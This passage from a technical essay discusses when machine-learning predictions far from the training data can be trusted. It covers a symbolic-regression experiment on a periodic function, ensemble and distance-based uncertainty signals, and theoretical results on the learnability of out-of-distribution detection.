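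The objection is convincing when the network often succeeds on unfamiliar inputs or fails on familiar ones. It matters less in the yard, where the network is accurate within the records and its error grows steadily with distance from them.

### Distant queries with settled answers

Rocha and colleagues constructed a case where the training data determine the correct outputs for some distant inputs. The target function is sin(x² + y²), which forms circular waves around the origin. They trained on 1,200 points in a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and tested at distances between 2.2 and 4.

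Training loss did not predict accuracy at these distances. Networks of sine units fitted the training data far better than ReLU networks but were still badly wrong further from it, and the one with the lowest training loss was among the worst there.

Symbolic regression recovered the target from the raw coordinates alone. The formula's squared error on the training data was about 10⁻³², roughly thirty orders of magnitude below that of the next distinct candidate. When the researchers removed the sine from the permitted operations, the best formula had an error of 0.022. This was far too large for data without noise, so it was clear from the training data alone that something was missing. With noisy measurements, an error of this size could easily be mistaken for noise.

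The formula repeats whenever r² grows by 2π, or about 6.28. In training, r² ran from 1 to 4.84. At r = 3, r² is 9, and subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which is inside the training range. The training data therefore determine the answer at r = 3, provided that the function really does repeat. The point r = 2.4 is closer to the training data, but its r² is 5.76, which no shift by 2π brings into the training range, so repetition alone does not determine the answer there.

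The test points had r² between 4.84 and 16. The settled ones fell in two bands, from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. Together the bands cover 6.27 of the 11.16-unit range, or 56.2%, and they contained 56.3% of the test points. On these points the formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

| Test points | Average distance to nearest example | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble error |
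|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (56.3%) | 1.16 | 0.78 | 4.43 |
| Not settled (43.7%) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 4.21 |

Both warning signals usually ranked settled points as less certain than unanswerable ones. In pairs with one point of each kind, distance made this error 69% of the time and ensemble disagreement 67% of the time. Rocha and colleagues conclude that being far from the data is different from being unanswerable, and that only a model with an exact hypothesis can tell the two apart.

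The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion well. But the distance score correctly flagged the networks' predictions as unreliable. The ensemble's error was above 4 on both groups, although the function stays between −1 and 1, and it was slightly larger on the settled points. The warnings were false only for someone who had the formula and therefore didn't need the ensemble. Anyone relying on the ensemble should have rejected all of these predictions.

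### Limits on learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

A detector must learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs using only familiar examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues examined when this is possible in principle. The learner receives examples from one distribution, then must classify inputs from both that distribution and another it has never encountered. The problem is learnable if, with enough examples, the learner's rule almost certainly performs within any chosen margin of the best possible rule.

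If the two distributions overlap, no rule can be perfect, since the same input may come from either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that the problem can remain unlearnable even when they do not overlap, which refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions. For example, the yard's records at speeds of 1.0 and 1.1 do not rule out that a speed of 1.05 belongs to the unfamiliar distribution.

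The problem becomes learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions always lie more than some known distance τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri use a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no permitted unfamiliar distribution could have produced it. Here, that rule is a nearest-neighbour threshold, which accepts everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the designer can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

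The same rule gives the convex hull if the familiar region is convex and its distribution has a density. As examples are added, the hull eventually covers almost all familiar inputs. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution, which fits the explosive growth in required examples that Balestriero and colleagues describe.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems but find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Detectors can therefore work well on benchmarks that pair clearly different image collections without contradicting the theory.

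A designer who relies on the positive results must learn τ from something other than the familiar examples. Many practical shifts leave no such gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the inputs can change gradually. Images can brighten by any amount, and a train leaving the yard passes through 3.1 and 3.2 metres per second on its way to 20.
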